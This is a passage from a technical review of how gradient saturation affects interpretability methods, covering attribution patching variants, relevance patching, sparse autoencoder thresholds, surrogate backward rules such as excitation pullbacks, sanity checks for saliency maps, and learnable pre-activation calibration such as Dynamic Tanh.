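|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9 | 12.6 | 96.3 | 11.7 |
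| EAP-IG | 62.4 | 49.7 | 97.6 | 44.3 |
| EAP-GP | 80.1 | 232.5 | 99.8 | 210.7 |

Flat stretches waste steps, which matters when there are only five. They don't make a path average wrong, because the output barely changes there and they should contribute little. EAP-GP places its steps differently, but its rule doesn't guarantee that the path ends at u′, so the support for it is measured faithfulness rather than a theorem. Using more than five steps sometimes made the circuits worse, and the paper suggests this is because gradients become unstable towards the end of the path.

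The table also shows how much the benefit depends on the task. Plain EAP already finds a nearly perfect circuit for Greater-Than. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranked attention heads without a path average, using patterns shared by the gradients of paraphrased prompts. The method matched or exceeded EAP and EAP-IG on twelve tasks. The paper did not measure saturation, but its result suggests that ranking heads in small models does not require a path average.

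### Relevance patching

Relevance patching also keeps the form of attribution patching, but it changes the backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with a coefficient ρ taken from layer-wise relevance propagation:

effect of n ≈ (n′ − n) · ρ

They compute ρ by backpropagation with four changes:

- Attention weights count as constants, so the signal passes only through the value vectors.
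- Layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size, also counts as multiplication by a constant.
- In GELU, z · Φ(z), the factor Φ(z) counts as a constant, so the backward pass multiplies by Φ(z) instead of the true slope.
- Where two signals multiply each other, as in a gate, each receives half of the usual gradient.

The GELU rule removes the vanishing gradient at GELU's minimum, where the slope is zero but Φ(z) is about 0.23. It doesn't help when z is strongly negative, because the slope and Φ(z) are then both close to zero. The method needs the same three passes as attribution patching.

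Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. For feed-forward layer outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP improved on attribution patching by a large margin for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream (the running sum that carries information between layers), and by a smaller margin for attention outputs.

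This is strong evidence that RelP is a better estimate for those components on this task, but not that saturation caused the original errors. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues cite an earlier explanation, which is that the failures in the residual stream come from large activations and the nonlinearity of layer normalisation.

RelP also makes the two-key problem worse. Treating attention weights as constants stops any signal from reaching the queries and keys, so their estimated effect is exactly zero.

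### A second-order correction

A straight-line estimate ignores curvature, so the next term of the Taylor expansion is a natural correction. Zhang and Wang write the change in activation, n′ − n, as δ and the matrix of second derivatives of M, called the Hessian, as H. The error of attribution patching is then:

true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Software can compute Hδ without building the matrix H, by differentiating the gradient. Adding ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate leaves an error that shrinks with the cube of the patch size. For large patches, Zhang and Wang split δ into K equal steps and apply the correction at each step, which reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of K².

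The tests covered attention heads in models with up to 9 billion parameters. Each error below is an average over the five heads with the largest true effects, expressed as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the factual task, the model has to recall a fact.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Path average, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
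| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not feasible |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not feasible |

The one-step correction overshot badly on Pythia-410M because the patches were too large for a two-term expansion. On factual recall, even the five-step correction left most of the error. An exact path average for a single component would have no error, so the fact that two different methods both stop near 40% suggests a source of error other than curvature.

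The correction also removes much of attribution patching's speed advantage. For each head and prompt, Zhang and Wang count two backward passes with one step and ten with five. By that count, correcting a head takes more computation than patching it directly, which needs one forward pass and gives the exact effect.

The two-key head shows how the repairs behave when the patch reverses a lead of 8. The path methods here assume the lead changes at a constant rate.

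| Method | Estimated change in the attention weight |
|---|---|
| Activation patching (exact) | −0.999 |
| Attribution patching | −0.005 |
| RelP | 0 |
| AtP\* | −0.999 |
| Path average, 5 steps | −0.947 |
| Second-order correction, 1 step | −0.048 |
| Second-order correction, 5 steps | −0.949 |

A single second-order step barely helps because the second derivative also vanishes in the flat region. The five-step version works because, like the path average, it reaches the steep part of the curve.

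Second derivatives are more useful as a warning. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 · |estimate|)

In the two-key example, R is 8, far above the recommended threshold of 0.3. Saturation shrinks the first and second derivatives by about the same factor, so their ratio stays large. In Pythia-410M, the threshold flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, although only 36% of the components it flagged were that far off. In GPT-2's IOI circuit, it flagged a head that attends to repeated names. This head ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it up to 12th.

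Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, not from the nonlinearity at the patched component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction that used only the local curvature produced errors above 750%.

Saturation could still be a cause despite this finding, because the network's response includes any saturated softmax in a later layer. The curvature of an activation function also cannot be used to detect saturation, since it is close to zero wherever the function is flat. But the finding suggests that looking for saturated units near a component is a poor way to predict whether its estimate is wrong. Zhang and Wang did not include AtP\* or RelP in their numerical comparison, so it does not show how those repairs rank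 on the same heads.

### Attention self-repair

An attention gradient can also vanish when softmax is not saturated. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a head with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three tokens whose values are 1, 1 and 0. If the first token's score drops sharply, softmax moves its weight to the second token, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair.

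Their proof starts from the chain rule. Let sⱼ be the attention weight on token j, aⱼ its score, and gⱼ the gradient of the model's output with respect to sⱼ. Raising aⱼ increases sⱼ at a rate of sⱼ(1 − sⱼ) and lowers every other weight sₖ at a rate of sⱼsₖ. Since the weights sum to 1, the contributions combine into:

gradient with respect to aⱼ = sⱼ · Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

In the saturated two-key head, this gradient is small because one of the two weights is almost zero. Under self-repair the weights can both be large, but gⱼ − gₖ is close to zero because the tokens contribute the same thing. Edin and colleagues call a token significant if its weight exceeds a small threshold ε. If g is equal for all significant tokens, their terms cancel and only the negligible tokens remain. The gradient for a significant token j is then at most:

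ε · sⱼ · Σ |gⱼ − gₖ|, summed over the negligible tokens k

Analyzing one token at a time can miss most of the tokens' combined effect. In the example, if the scores are 5, 5 and 0, the output is 0.997. Setting one of the high scores to 0 lowers the output by 0.003, but setting both to 0 lowers it by 0.33.

Recomputing the softmax exactly does not recover this effect, because the exact result of changing one score is also close to zero. Activation patching of a single score therefore agrees with the gradient. As with redundant evidence in images, the disagreement is over whether to measure what each token does alone or what the tokens do together.

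Edin and colleagues change the backward pass to approximate the joint effect. The model runs normally, but during backpropagation they recompute the softmax from scores divided by a temperature of 2. This flattens the weights and gives tokens with negligible weight more influence on the gradient. In the example, the product of the weights on the first and third tokens rises from 0.0017 to 0.019. The change also reduces ordinary saturation, because a score lead of 8 becomes a lead of 4. They chose the temperature by trying it on Gemma-2 2B rather than deriving it from the proof.

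Their full method, GIM, also treats the scaling factor of layer normalisation as a constant, and it halves the gradient wherever two signals that depend on the same input are multiplied. For example, when the shared input in (4 · 3) × (5 · 3) = 180 drops from 3 to 0, the product falls by 180. Without halving, the estimated fall is 360, because the product rule counts the input once for each factor.

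On a public benchmark of circuit-finding methods, GIM averaged 2.13 on a measure of how much performance the circuits retain, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for EAP. On a second measure, which ignores the sign of each edge's score, GIM scored about the same as EAP-IG.

The temperature change probably accounts for only a small part of this gain. Edin and colleagues removed the changes one at a time in a related test, which measures how much the prediction worsens without the highest-ranked input words. For Gemma-2 2B on a set of yes-or-no questions, the full method scored 0.59. Without the temperature change it scored 0.53, without the fixed normalisation 0.37, and without halving 0.09. For some other models and datasets, removing the temperature change improved the score.

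Self-repair appears to be common. Edin and colleagues found it in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 cases per input, depending on the model and dataset. They counted a case when at least two tokens had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal values of g.

Zhang and Wang found GIM less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. However, they measured the effect of patching one head at a time, whereas GIM is meant to estimate joint effects. Edin and colleagues accept that the right choice depends on whether a real intervention would change the interacting scores together. GIM is based on the assumption that it always would, which they call naive.

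### Thresholds in sparse autoencoders

Many circuit studies now use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activation as a weighted sum of a few learned directions called features. The encoder computes a pre-activation for every feature, and a threshold sets most of them to zero. A ReLU encoder keeps every positive value, while a TopK encoder keeps only the k largest, such as 16 of 32,768 in one public set of autoencoders for the small model Pythia-70M. A feature below the threshold has a local derivative of exactly zero, however close it is.

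Some features, called dead features, stay below the threshold on every input. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found almost no dead features for GPT-2, but 72% of features were dead for AlphaFold3, a model of protein structure. A zero gradient prevents dead features from learning during training, but like dead ReLU units, they do not distort an analysis after training.

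However, an intervention can activate a feature that is inactive on the current input. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied attribution graphs, which use gradients to predict how changing a feature in one layer alters the features in the next. Suppose that k = 1, so only the feature with the largest pre-activation is active, and that two features have pre-activations of 1.00 and 0.98. If an intervention lowers the first by 0.03, the second replaces it, and the outputs change from (1.00, 0) to (0, 0.98). A standard attribution graph keeps the original selection and predicts (0.97, 0).

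In the TopK autoencoders that Li tested, setting one feature to zero changed which features the next layer selected in 74% to 89% of cases. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change, on average. With a ReLU encoder, the features that crossed zero accounted for only 5%, because a ReLU output grows gradually from zero instead of jumping.

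Li's remedy is similar to the exact softmax in AtP\*. It uses gradients to predict the change in every pre-activation, including those of inactive features, and then applies the threshold again:

predicted features = TopK(pre-activations + predicted changes)

On the Pythia-70M autoencoders, this lowered the median error of the predicted change from 0.739 to 0.121, where predicting no change gives an error of 1. Adding the second selection also made path averages and the exact softmax more accurate. However, at the number of interventions Li timed, rerunning the affected part of the model was faster and gave exact results.

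Better predictions of the features did not lead to better predictions of the model's behaviour. Li inserted the predicted features into the model and measured its preference for the correct verb form. The average error was 0.146 logits with the standard graph and 0.285 with the new selection, which was worse than the 0.237 from predicting no change. An autoencoder reconstructs an activation only approximately. In the real model, the part it leaves out also changes, which offsets much of the jump between features. Li's test held that part fixed, so the jumps affected the output too much.

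## Changing only the backward pass

RelP and GIM leave a language model's computation alone and alter only how gradients travel back through it. The same approach works for any activation function φ. The forward pass computes φ(z) as usual, while the backward pass multiplies the arriving gradient by a surrogate slope g(z) in place of the true derivative φ′(z):

forward: activation = φ(z)

backward: gradient at z = g(z) × gradient at the activation

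Because g is not used in the forward pass, the network's predictions do not change. The analyst also needs no baseline or retraining. In a library such as PyTorch, the analyst can write a ReLU with its own backward function and swap it into a trained network in a few lines of code.

### A ReLU just below zero

Suppose a ReLU has a pre-activation of −0.1 and the gradient arriving at its output is 1. The ReLU's true derivative is zero there, so no gradient passes back. A leaky slope passes back a small constant fraction of the gradient for every negative pre-activation. A soft gate passes back a fraction that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the pre-activation increases.

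| Backward rule | z = −1 | z = −0.1 | z = 0.1 | z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True derivative | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaky slope of 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 1 | 1 |
| Soft gate σ(z/0.3) | 0.034 | 0.417 | 0.583 | 0.966 |
| Soft gate Φ(z/0.6) | 0.048 | 0.434 | 0.566 | 0.952 |

The soft gates have similar values at z = −0.1 and z = 0.1, so they also weaken the gradient through a unit that is barely on. Φ(z/0.6) is the probability that z would be positive after adding normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.6, so it equals the true derivative averaged over noise in that one pre-activation. In a whole network, the rule treats the noise at different units as independent, although a real change in the input shifts their pre-activations together.

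A surrogate slope lets some signal through a flat region, and the amount depends on the rule. In the earlier network 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1), each feature contributes 0.5 but has a gradient of zero. The pre-activation is −1, so x₁ gets 0.075 from the leaky slope and 0.048 from the gate Φ(z/0.6). If the network also added 0.1x₃, with x₃ = 1, then x₃ would get 0.1 under both rules and outrank x₁, although it contributes only a fifth as much.

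### Activation maximisation

Activation maximisation follows the gradient of a chosen unit's output f(x), starting from a noisy image x:

new x = R(x + μ · ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖)

Here μ is the step size and R is an optional clean-up, such as a slight blur. In *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization*, Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024) found that this search fails even on very simple functions. One such function sums ReLU(pixel) over an image whose pixels range from −1 (black) to 1 (white). The sum is largest when the image is completely white, but a pixel that starts below zero has no gradient, so it never changes.

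With leaky ReLUs in both passes, dark pixels do move, but more slowly than bright ones, and the search can get stuck at a poor solution. A simplified version of another of their examples is f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−0.2x), which equals 1 at x = 1 but only 0.2 at x = −1. From a negative starting point, the true gradient is −0.2, so the search ends at −1. With a slope of 0.3 in the backward pass alone, the first ReLU contributes 0.3 and the second −0.2, for a total of +0.1. The search then moves right, and the surrogate gradient helps by initially lowering the output to 0 so that it can then rise to 1.

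Linse and colleagues' method, ProxyGrad, runs the original ReLU network forwards. A copy with the same weights but leaky slopes then computes the gradient from the original's activations. They tested it on the class units of ResNet18, an image classifier, starting from noise on a grey background. The scores below are approximate averages for the better slopes, measured on the unmodified network.

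| Steps | Blur and small rotations | True gradient | ProxyGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 40 | 50 |
| 10 | Yes | 30 | 40 |
| 500 | No | 300 | 330 |
| 500 | Yes | 100 | 130 |

Using leaky ReLUs in both passes tended to give lower scores than the true gradient, because the search then optimises the image for a different network. Linse and colleagues also thought the ProxyGrad images, which they made with a slope of 0.075, looked cleaner. Scores fell again when the slope was too high. At 0.3, the image for "poncho" filled with something like animal faces, possibly because a part of ResNet18 that detects faces dominates the altered gradient. Linse and colleagues advise users to try several slopes.

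The surrogate gradient only guides the search, and the unmodified network then scores the image the search finds, so it matters little here that the surrogate is not the true gradient. A heat map has no such built-in check, because the altered gradient is itself the explanation.

### Excitation pullbacks

Satkiewicz (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on ReLU Networks*, uses a soft gate to produce heat maps. The starting point is that ReLU multiplies z by a gate that is either 0 or 1. For a given input, a ReLU network is then a chain of weight matrices W and gates G, leaving biases aside:

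output = G_L W_L … G₂ W₂ G₁ W₁ x

The true gradient depends on which gates are open but not on how strongly each unit is excited. Satkiewicz considers this a source of noise. An example is the score ReLU(w₁·x) − ReLU(w₂·x), where w₂ is a copy of w₁ with many entries set to zero. If the second unit is barely on, the gradient is w₁ − w₂, and the entries they share cancel. If the second unit is barely off, the gradient is w₁. The score is almost the same in both cases, but the heat map is very different. This problem resembles shattered gradients more than saturation.

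An excitation pullback is the vector that results from running backpropagation with soft gates:

gradient at z = σ(z/0.3) × gradient at the activation

A later revision of the paper uses Φ(z/0.6) instead. Under either rule, the weight of a path through the network is the product of its gates. With Φ(z/0.6), a path through five units with pre-activations of 0.1 has a weight of about 0.06, while a path through five units at 1 has a weight of 0.78. The true gradient gives both paths a weight of 1. It gives no weight to a path blocked by one unit just below zero, whereas both rules give that path some weight. A unit at −3 still passes back almost nothing, so the method cannot recover a signal lost deep in ReLU's flat region.

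Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in a small window, has a similar on-off gradient. Pullbacks spread that gradient over the window with a softmax. For transformers, the revision handles GELU and attention much as RelP does.

The 2025 version relied on pictures from pretrained ResNet50, VGG11 and DenseNet121 networks. Its pullbacks outlined recognisable objects where ordinary gradients looked like noise. Similar quality was harder to achieve with newer pretrained weights for ResNet50, perhaps because a single temperature (the 0.3 or 0.6 that divides z) no longer suited every unit.

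The revision adds measurements on 1,000 ImageNet images for ResNet50, VGG11 and PVT, an image transformer. Infidelity is the error in using the map to predict how the class score changes when random patches of the image are replaced. Focus tests localisation on mosaics of several images. Faithfulness correlation compares the attribution in a set of patches with the change in score when those patches are turned grey. Sensitivity is again the map's largest relative change under slight noise. Each table cell gives the value for the ordinary gradient, then for the pullback.

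| Measure | ResNet50 | VGG11 | PVT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 83.3 → 6.0 | 100.1 → 16.3 | 8.9 → 6.3 |
| Focus (higher is better) | 0.63 → 0.75 | 0.54 → 0.61 | 0.56 → 0.62 |
| Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | 0.24 → 0.39 | 0.46 → 0.61 | 0.11 → 0.12 |
| Sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.95 → 0.12 | 0.90 → 0.21 | 1.03 → 1.07 |

On VGG11, integrated gradients had an infidelity of 75.8 and DeepLIFT 85.7, both far worse than the pullback. Pullbacks are also much faster than path averages. The pullback took 0.13 seconds for a batch of ten images on VGG11, while integrated gradients took 13.8 seconds.

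Satkiewicz also added soft gates to three methods that combine several gradients, including SmoothGrad, and used a fifth measure, which made 60 comparisons across the three networks. Pullbacks were better in 46 and worse in 7, and the other 7 were inconclusive. Five of the seven worse results were on the fifth measure, which tests whether the prediction varies more when random values replace pixels with larger attributions.

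The infidelity test rescales each map to best fit the score changes, so it measures the map's pattern, not its size. The result also depends on the temperature. On ResNet50, infidelity was 25.5 with Φ(z/0.3) and 6.0 with Φ(z/0.6).

### The path stability hypothesis

Good scores on such measures do not explain why a soft gate should describe a network that uses hard ones. In the 2025 version, Satkiewicz offered a hypothesis about training to fill this gap. A path picks one unit from each layer, and the output of a ReLU network is a sum over paths:

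output = Σ (1 if every unit on the path is on, otherwise 0) × (product of its weights) × (input feature where it starts)

Under the path stability hypothesis, each input has a set of important paths that becomes fixed early in training. From then on, a sum over only those paths should correlate strongly, for instance above 0.9, with the network's real output on the training data. Under the hypothesis, the final pre-activations also encode this set, so soft gates give its paths the most weight.

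If both parts hold, the network behaves like a linear model with a fixed set of features, plus noise from gates that keep switching. The pullback then approximates the gradient of that linear model. Satkiewicz answers the objection that a pullback is not the network's gradient by arguing that the linear model accounts for most of the decision, so its gradient is more faithful than the network's own.

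The support for the hypothesis is indirect. Satkiewicz cites pruning research showing that small parts of a network can account for most of its performance, and treats the clear pictures as further evidence. The argument from the pictures is partly circular, because the hypothesis is also the reason for trusting them. The paper did not track paths during training, and the revision moves the hypothesis to an appendix as a subject for future work.

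Even if the hypothesis is true, it concerns outputs, and functions with highly correlated outputs can have different gradients. Satkiewicz's own argument about noise relies on a similar fact, that neighbouring inputs can have nearly equal scores and very different gradients.

### Guided backpropagation and the recovered image

An earlier family of altered backward rules shows why clear pictures are weak evidence. Let R be the gradient arriving at a ReLU from above. The methods differ in when they let R pass:

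- A saliency map passes R if z is positive.
- DeconvNet passes R if R is positive.
- Guided backpropagation passes R only if both are positive.

Guided backpropagation produces much sharper images than a saliency map. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that these images can have little to do with the network's decision. They analyzed a small, untrained convolutional network with random weights. The filters that respond to a patch of the image all point roughly towards that patch, so their sum is close to the patch. Backpropagation multiplies each filter by the weight that connects it to the chosen class before adding them. These weights have random signs, so in a saliency map the filters cancel to noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative weights, which prevents the cancellation, and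 with enough filters the result approximates the input image for every class.

About a thousand filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1 when each covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours. Small filters are essential. Even with 70,000 hidden units, a fully connected network gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

In trained networks, the filters block some patches, such as those without edges, so guided backpropagation recovers only part of the image. Nie and colleagues compared maps for two random classes on 10,000 images. In VGG-16, saliency maps differed far more between classes than guided backpropagation maps did. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. This changed the saliency map greatly but left the guided backpropagation map almost the same.

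Other backward rules are insensitive to the class for a different reason. One version of layer-wise relevance propagation keeps only positive contributions, which amounts to multiplying many non-negative matrices. Their product turns every starting signal towards the same direction, so the map barely depends on the class. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) notes that this convergence can occur only when a method modifies backpropagation.

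Neither argument applies to soft gates, because they depend only on z, let negative gradients through, and leave the signs of the weights unchanged. In the random network of Nie and colleagues, the class weights would still cancel, so a pullback would be noise, just as a saliency map is.

However, an earlier method shows the risk of relying on such an argument. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) proposed RectGrad, which passes a gradient only if its product with the unit's activation exceeds a threshold. They argued that the 2018 proof did not apply to RectGrad, and their maps did change when an altered image fooled the network. But in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) proved a broader result that covers RectGrad, and found that RectGrad's maps also resembled the input in a network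 with random weights.

### Randomisation tests

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) turned this concern into a general test. An explanation of a trained network should change when random weights replace the learned ones. The test randomises the weights all at once, layer by layer from the top down, or one layer at a time, and compares the maps before and after. Wang and colleagues describe a companion test that retrains the network on shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation's maps hardly change in either test, and Sarpong and Commey list such failures as typical of altered backward rules.

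Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, found that maps from integrated gradients still look like the photograph after the network is randomised, because the method multiplies the average gradient by the image. Without that factor, the maps soon looked random. The test result also depends on how similarity is measured. Rank correlation fell to about zero as soon as they randomised the top layer, with or without the factor, while a measure of visual structure still showed a resemblance.

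The choice of images also affects the results of sanity checks. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) trained networks on pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network, so it passed. Results on single-object pictures are harder to interpret, because a map of the relevant object looks much like a partial copy of the image.

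Zheng and colleagues conclude that guided maps show which input information reaches the decision, not how important it is. Their theory also explains why such maps do well in tests that remove high-scoring pixels. Those pixels feed many active units, so removing them disrupts the prediction. A map can therefore pass such a test even if it is insensitive to the network's weights.

This limits what the infidelity and faithfulness results show about pullbacks, since both are computed by altering parts of the image and observing the score. The only randomisation check in the revised paper compares the map for the correct class with that for a random class. On VGG11, the average correlation was 0.064 for pullbacks and 0.053 for gradients (lower is better).

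Those averages understate the size of the correlations, because positive and negative values have evidently cancelled. The standard deviations, 0.33 and 0.29, are too large for averages of absolute values. Combining the mean and the standard deviation gives a typical size of 0.34 for pullbacks and 0.29 for gradients. On this network, pullbacks are therefore slightly less specific to the class than gradients, but much more specific than guided backpropagation, whose maps are nearly identical across classes.

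A variant called PullbackAscent takes five steps of activation maximisation from the original image and uses the change in the image as the explanation. Its typical correlation between classes was 0.19, compared with 0.07 for the same procedure with true gradients.

The revision reports no test with randomised weights. The cancellation argument suggests that pullbacks would pass one, but their low sensitivity to noise does not show this. As the temperature rises, every soft gate approaches 0.5, and in a network of ReLUs and linear layers the map for a class becomes the same for every image. Noise in the image would not change such a map, but the map would explain nothing about a particular prediction. On ResNet50, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 lowered sensitivity from 0.197 to 0.105 and the faithfulness correlation from 0.38 to 0.33.

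## Learnable calibration of pre-activations

Leaky slopes and soft gates change only the gradient that the analyst computes. Pre-activation calibration changes the network itself, so that its true gradient has a better chance of surviving. It replaces the activation φ(z) with:

φ(a(z − c))

Training adjusts two extra parameters, the scale a and the centre c, along with the weights. A scale below 1 stretches the curve horizontally, so the same pre-activation lies closer to the steep middle. The centre shifts the curve sideways, so a tanh is steepest at z = c instead of at zero.

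### Gradients of the calibrated unit

Let u = a(z − c) be the number that now enters the activation function. By the chain rule, the output y = φ(u) changes at these rates:

∂y/∂z = a · φ′(u)

∂y/∂a = (z − c) · φ′(u)

∂y/∂c = −a · φ′(u)

The rate for z is the unit's new local derivative. Training uses the rates for a and c to adjust those parameters. If many units share one a, training sums their contributions.

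Lowering a shrinks the factor a in ∂y/∂z, but it also moves u towards zero, where φ′(u) is larger. For tanh, φ′(u) is sech²(u), which equals 1 − tanh²(u). At z = 4, with c = 0, the two effects combine as follows:

| Scale a | u | Output | Local derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.999 | 0.0013 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.964 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.762 | 0.105 |
| 0.193 | 0.772 | 0.648 | 0.112 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.380 | 0.086 |

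For a unit tanh(az) at z = 4, lowering a from 1 to 0.25 makes the derivative with respect to z about 78 times larger. It also lowers the output from 0.999 to 0.762, so the next layer receives a weaker signal. Multiplying the next layer's weights by 1.31 would correct this at z = 4 but not in general. At z = 1, the original unit outputs 0.762, while the calibrated one would give only 0.32 even after the correction. The later weights therefore have to adapt through training.

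### Limits of scaling and shifting

No scale gives tanh a slope above 0.112 at z = 4. Multiplying the derivative a · sech²(az) by z gives u · sech²(u), which depends only on u and peaks at about 0.448. It follows that:

a · sech²(az) ≤ 0.448 / |z|

Scaling alone can therefore produce a slope of 1 only where |z| is below about 0.45, and tanh is not saturated there anyway.

A similar limit applies to other S-shaped functions that pass through the origin, never rise above 1 and get steadily flatter away from zero. The slope at z cannot exceed the average slope between 0 and z, which is at most 1/|z|. A multiplier after the activation function can raise the slope, but it raises the output by the same factor. With a = 0.25 and z = 4, a slope of 1 would require a multiplier of about 9.5 and give an output of 7.3.

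Shifting has no such limit for a single input. With c = 4 and a = 1, the slope at z = 4 is exactly 1 and the output is 0. But a unit receives many different inputs, and the same shift affects them all:

| Pre-activation z | Slope with c = 0 | Slope with c = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0099 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.0013 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.00018 | 0.42 |
| −4 | 0.0013 | 0.00000045 |

A shift works well if the inputs cluster on one side of zero. If some lie at 4 and others at −4, moving the centre away from zero takes it further from one group, and no combination of a and c can give both groups a slope above 0.112.

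### Learning the parameters from a flat region

The gradients for a and c contain φ′(u), so they vanish in deep saturation too. For tanh with a = 1 and c = 0, the derivative of the output with respect to a is 0.0054 at z = 4 and about 8 × 10⁻⁸ at z = 10. Training can hardly correct a unit that starts this deep in saturation. Starting values matter a great deal. With a = 0.25 at the start, the derivative at z = 4 is 1.68, about 300 times larger than with a = 1.

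Sharing a parameter across inputs helps somewhat, because inputs in the activation function's steep region still provide a gradient. But training then adjusts the parameter mainly to the inputs that were not saturated to begin with.

Even when the gradient has not vanished, training may not reduce *a*. If a nearly binary output lowers the loss, training will raise *a* and saturate the unit further.

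### What the preceding layer can absorb

In an ordinary linear layer, z = w·x + b. Substituting this into the calibrated pre-activation gives:

a(z − c) = (aw)·x + a(b − c)

The right-hand side is an ordinary pre-activation with weights aw and bias a(b − c). A network without calibration could learn those values directly, so calibration changes how the network trains but not which functions it can represent here.

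The effect on training is easiest to see without the bias and centre. Let v = aw be the effective weights and g the gradient of the loss with respect to v. An ordinary network changes v by −ηg in one small step of gradient descent, where η is the learning rate. In the calibrated network, both w and a change, and together they change v by approximately:

−η · (a² · g + (g·w) · w)

With a = 0.25, the part proportional to g is a sixteenth of the ordinary step. The other part lengthens or shortens the weight vector along its current direction. Optimisers that rescale each parameter's step, such as Adam, would update the weights differently.

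In *Geometry, Not Statistics* (Zaied, 2026), a small image classifier used the activation z · σ(βz), with a learned β, after batch normalisation, which has its own learned scale γ. The sharpness of the gate σ(βz) depends on both scales through their product βγ. Over 25 passes through the training data, the average β rose from 1 to 3.24, but the average product reached only 2.47 because γ fell in some layers. Judging by β alone would therefore overestimate how sharp the gates had become.

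The absorption argument fails in several cases:

- If the linear layer has no bias, it cannot absorb the centre.
- If a or c depends on the current input, fixed weights cannot reproduce it.
- If a function shifts only its gate, as in z · σ(z + Δ), changing the incoming weights and bias would also change the z outside the gate.
- If calibration acts on a transformer's residual stream, no single layer can absorb it. Many layers write to the stream, and many later ones read it. Rescaling what one layer writes would affect all of those readers, while a calibration in front of one reader affects only that reader.

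Adding calibration to a trained network changes its outputs unless the weights and bias are adjusted to compensate exactly. Replacing w with w/a and b with b/a + c does this by making u equal to the original pre-activation. But the unit then stays at the same point on its flat curve, and the gradients with respect to the network's inputs don't change because the network still computes the same function. Moving the unit to a steeper point changes that function, so the network usually needs retraining.

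### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation, a standard part of image networks since 2015, already contains a learned scale and shift. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, give the general formula for normalisation layers:

output = γ · (z − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the pre-activations, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are learned for each channel. If an activation function follows directly, this is a calibration with:

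a = γ / √(σ² + ε)

c = μ − β/a

Batch normalisation measures the mean μ and variance σ² on each training batch instead of learning them by gradient descent, so it can recentre pre-activations that are deep in a flat region, where a learned centre would receive almost no gradient. For example, if pre-activations have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, it immediately moves the mean to zero when the scale γ is 1 and the shift β is 0. Training can still move the pre-activations back into a flat region by changing γ and β.

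After training, batch normalisation typically uses stored averages of μ and σ², so a and c are fixed and a preceding linear layer can absorb them. Layer normalisation, the usual choice in transformers, computes the mean and variance separately for every token. Its effective scale and centre vary with the input, so fixed weights cannot absorb them.

### Dynamic Tanh and Derf

Zhu and colleagues noticed that layer normalisation in trained transformers often acts like a tanh. When they plotted outputs against inputs for deeper layers, the points formed an S-shaped curve. About 99% of the values lay on its nearly straight middle, and the layer squashed the few extreme ones. They therefore replaced each normalisation layer with Dynamic Tanh (DyT):

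DyT(x) = γ · tanh(αx) + β

Each DyT layer learns one scale α for the whole layer and a separate γ and β for each channel. DyT adds a saturating function to the residual stream where there was previously a normalisation layer, and keeps the network's activation functions, such as GELU. The squashing is deliberate, and training diverged when Zhu and colleagues kept α but removed the tanh.

The learned α closely tracked the reciprocal of the standard deviation of the layer's inputs during and after training. If α equals this value, the activation's slope is 42% of its slope at zero for an input one standard deviation from zero, and 1% for an input three standard deviations away. A single α therefore works for typical inputs but leaves extreme ones saturated.

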